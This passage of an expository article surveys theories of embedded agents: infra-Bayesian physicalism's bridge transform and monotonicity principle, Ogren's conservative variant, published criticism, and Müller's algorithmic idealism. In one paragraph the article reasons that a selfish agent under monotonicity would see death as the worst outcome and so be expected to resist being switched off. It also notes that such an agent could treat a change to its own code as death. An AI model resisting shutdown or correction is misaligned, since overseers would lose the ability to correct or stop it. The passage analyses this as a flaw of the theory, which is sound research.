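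The agent also has to leave its own future behaviour open, since otherwise it can't meaningfully ask what would happen if it acted differently. Soares asked what that question means for an agent that is a deterministic part of the world, and this is part of the answer.

An agent that knows a program's output faces a similar difficulty. It is certain that 2 + 2 is 4, so any change to the answer conflicts with its hypothesis and, under the transform, the universe runs 2 + 2. The programs the world runs then seem to depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the universe, so once it has learned a fact, the physical state of its memory contains that fact. This reply doesn't work for the world with only a lamp, which has nowhere to keep such a memory, but it is more convincing for a hypothesis that includes the agent's hardware. They also suggest that two rational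 agents who know about each other should be able to agree on which facts are present in the world, but they have no theorem showing this.

Averaging hypotheses too early can hide a program that is running. Suppose that in one hypothesis a lamp shows the program's output, and in another it shows the opposite. The transform detects the running program in both. But if the agent first averages the two with equal weight, the lamp has a 50% chance of being on whatever the program outputs, and the transform no longer detects the program. Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the transform to each hypothesis separately, then combine the results.

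### The monotonicity principle

Kosoy and Appel designed a transform that can't show that a program isn't running, because a closer look at the world may reveal details that depend on additional programs. Under a microscope, for example, the lamp that is always off might show a faint flicker that depends on the program's output. If the agent had already ruled out that the world runs the program, this observation would contradict its earlier belief. Kosoy and Appel wanted more detailed knowledge to narrow down the possibilities without bringing back any that had been ruled out.

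But because the agent judges its options by the worst case, it can't care about preventing a program from running. Suppose designers assign a loss of 10 if the world runs a program that simulates a person in pain, and 0 if it doesn't. Under the transform, the program may be running even when nothing in the world depends on it, so the worst-case loss stays at 10 whatever the agent does to prevent the simulation. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that an agent's loss never increase when the world runs more programs, which they call the monotonicity principle.

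In a comment on the theory, Kosoy illustrated the principle with an agent that has no memory and can have only two experiences, seeing a red room or seeing a green one. Under the principle, a world where it has both experiences must be at least as good as a world where it has only one, and either experience must be at least as good as none, even if the red room is a torture chamber. For an agent that cares only about itself, extra copies of itself can therefore never be bad, and death is the worst possible outcome, which is a reason to expect it to resist being switched off. For an agent that cares about other things, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters to it.

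Most people don't have preferences like these. They can imagine lives worse than no life, and worlds it would be better not to create. Kosoy and Appel considered several responses. The principle might hold only for perfect physicalists, and people may not be physicalists by nature. The formalism might contain a mistake. Or one might accept the principle, even though it looks odd. They also suggested that an agent can never be certain that death will end its experience, because it has never died before, and the possibility of something afterwards could make death look better than the worst outcome. But this explains a preference for death over torture by a belief in an afterlife, and many people have the preference without the belief.

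They thought an AI with a monotonic version of a person's goals would still usually do what that person wanted. It would go wrong if it had to choose between the destruction of everything and something even worse, or if it created several separate worlds and some of them were terrible. They saw little incentive for it to create such worlds, but acknowledged that they might have overlooked other failures. These cases may be rare, but a mistake in one would be about as bad as possible. About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy still considered monotonicity the strongest objection to it, and every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange.

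### A version without monotonicity

Ogren removes the principle by changing the transform. The 2021 version, which Ogren calls the liberal bridge transform, keeps every contribution that meets the two conditions. The conservative bridge transform starts with only the contributions in which α is as large as the conditions allow, then adds those needed to make the result a valid set. In effect, the agent assumes that a program is running only if the agent's hypothesis leaves no other option.

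| Hypothesis | Liberal transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp copies the program, output unknown | the program runs | the program runs |
| The lamp is always off, output unknown | it may or may not run | it doesn't run |
| The lamp is always off, output known to be 1 | the program runs | the program runs |

An agent that uses the conservative transform can have a reason to prevent a simulation of a person in pain. If it is selfish and has several copies, it can also care about all of them, whereas Kosoy and Appel's definition of a selfish agent counted only the best-off copy.

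Ogren also defines a general form for beliefs about running programs, the "computationalist hypothesis", in which the agent can't be certain of a program's output unless the world runs the program. The conservative transform can produce every hypothesis of this kind, but the liberal transform can't, because every hypothesis it produces leaves open the possibility that every program is running.

The second and third rows of the table show the drawback of the conservative transform. An agent that moves from one to the other has only learned that the output is 1, but the possibility that the program is running, which had been ruled out, is now allowed again. Learning more should eliminate possibilities without adding any, as it does under the liberal transform. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair in 2021. They called it an easy way to escape monotonicity and expected it to damage the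 agent's ability to learn.

Ogren acknowledges that the property is lost, and calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest remaining gap. Closing that gap would require proving that the agent's losses approach those of an agent that knew the truth from the start. Until someone proves this, or proves that it is impossible, it is hard to know whether the conservative transform solves the problem or replaces it with a worse one. Ogren also suggests listing the properties that a bridge transform should have and proving that only one transform has them all. That would help, since Kosoy and Appel admit that they justify their definition mainly by its pleasing mathematical properties.

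### Criticism and later work

Few people have checked this work in detail. In 2023, a mathematician who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for three and a half months published a mostly critical review. He reported that, according to Kosoy, only three people fully understood the main series of posts. He had expected the long formal development to solve most of the problems of embedded agents but found surprisingly few results, though he considered them impressive for two people working on hard problems for a few years. He advised newcomers to try the problems themselves before spending months on the existing mathematics.

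He also doubted that real AI systems would resemble any idealized agent closely enough for the theory to help. He argued that a better mathematical theory of rational choice would not have helped British generals predict Napoleon's movements, or helped Napoleon's teacher raise a more peaceful man. This is a good objection to using the theory to forecast what a particular AI will do. It is a weaker objection to using the theory to work out what a correct bridge rule would be, because an ideal can define the right answer even when no real system reaches it.

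Some readers agreed with the reviewer that monotonicity was a fatal flaw. One of them also thought that no prior could protect people from an AI with good evidence that it was in a simulation. Another reader objected to how infra-Bayesianism handles Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice. The method assigns awkward cases an infinitely good outcome so that a worst-case reasoner will ignore them, and the reader thought one might as well exclude them by hand. Kosoy replied that newer formulations don't need this device. She added that an infra-Bayesian learner provably converges on the best reward in a broad class of repeated puzzles like this, while classical reinforcement learners can fail. However, that result concerns Cartesian agents and doesn't show that physicalist agents can learn.

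A later proposal redefines learning for a physicalist agent in terms of mathematics and leaves the agent's uncertainty about physics to its prior. No agent can be guaranteed to learn the physics of its world, because a single experiment may do permanent damage, as with the anvil. But an agent can learn what programs output if it has a computer and plenty of time, and if the calculations have no harmful side effects. If this is the best guarantee available, the agent's knowledge of its own sensors will depend heavily on a prior that nobody has yet specified.

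### Starting from the observer

Dai, Kosoy and Appel all begin with possible worlds and look for the agent in them, whereas *Algorithmic Idealism* (Müller, 2026) begins with the observer. It develops the approach of *Mind before matter*, in which the external world is a useful fiction for predicting what comes next.

Müller introduces the theory with a story set in 2048. A dying patient has paid a company to scan their brain and run a simulation of them after death. The patient asks the doctor whether they will really wake up in the computer. The doctor, a former physicist, calls this a non-question, because the patient already knows that there is a human being now and that there will be a computer running a simulation later. Müller thinks the patient has asked something physics doesn't answer. The doctor has a complete physical hypothesis but no bridge from it to what the patient should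 expect.

Müller sees quantum theory as a reason to treat expectations as more basic than facts about the world. Physicists disagree about what a particle's quantum state represents before anyone measures it, but they agree on the probabilities it gives for the result. Müller's proposal is a separate theory, not a new interpretation of quantum theory. It extends Solomonoff's kind of induction to every situation, including duplication and simulation. The observer's present state and a universal prior determine what the observer should expect next. The theory doesn't start with a world, so there is no need to locate the observer in one.

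The more exotic predictions of Müller's theory differ from those of theories that count observers. Müller concludes that you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, a brain with false memories produced by random fluctuations, however many there are. In some cosmological theories, Boltzmann brains may vastly outnumber ordinary brains, and someone who counts observers should then expect to be one. UDASSA also differs from Müller's theory here, because extra copies can add weight to an experience. Müller also concludes that shutting down a simulation doesn't in general end the lives of its inhabitants.

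Outsiders can't check predictions like these. If the patient wakes up in the simulation, the doctor sees only a running computer, as he would have expected anyway. Müller argues that if the theory's publicly testable predictions are right, they are evidence for the private ones too. This evidence is weak, since ordinary physics makes the same public predictions without implying the private ones. A better argument for the theory is that it derives the appearance of simple laws, which standard physics takes for granted. But the derivation starts from a prior that favours short programs, so part of the simplicity is assumed.

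### What each theory still assumes

| Theory | Where the bridge comes from | What someone still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| UDT | what depends logically on the agent's algorithm | a prior over worlds, a way to recognise the algorithm, the set of inputs |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | the bridge transform | a prior over hypotheses, the agent's source code, the sets of actions and observations |
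| Algorithmic idealism | there is no world to connect to at the start | a description of the observer's state, a universal prior, the assumption that induction works everywhere |

All three theories need a prior and a specification of what goes into the agent's input or the observer's state. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, an agent can work out that the world runs its code on the input "red" without being told where its camera is, but "red" must already be on the list of possible observations. If engineers add an infrared camera whose readings aren't on the list, the agent has no input that could represent them. Müller assumes that a finite amount of non-quantum information can describe an observer, which some researchers dispute for human beings.

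The assumption that the agent knows its own code is also strong. A program can contain a copy of its own text, so the assumption can be met, but damage can make it false. Suppose a pill or a faulty chip slightly changes the robot's program. A physicalist agent can foresee that the world will stop running G, something Bensinger thought AIXI could hardly learn to expect. But it would count the change as its own death, even if the altered program still pursued nearly the same goals. Kosoy and Appel listed uncertainty about the source code as a topic for further research, and later noted that it might not be necessary. Ogren adds that formal guarantees for a physicalist agent still require assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory.
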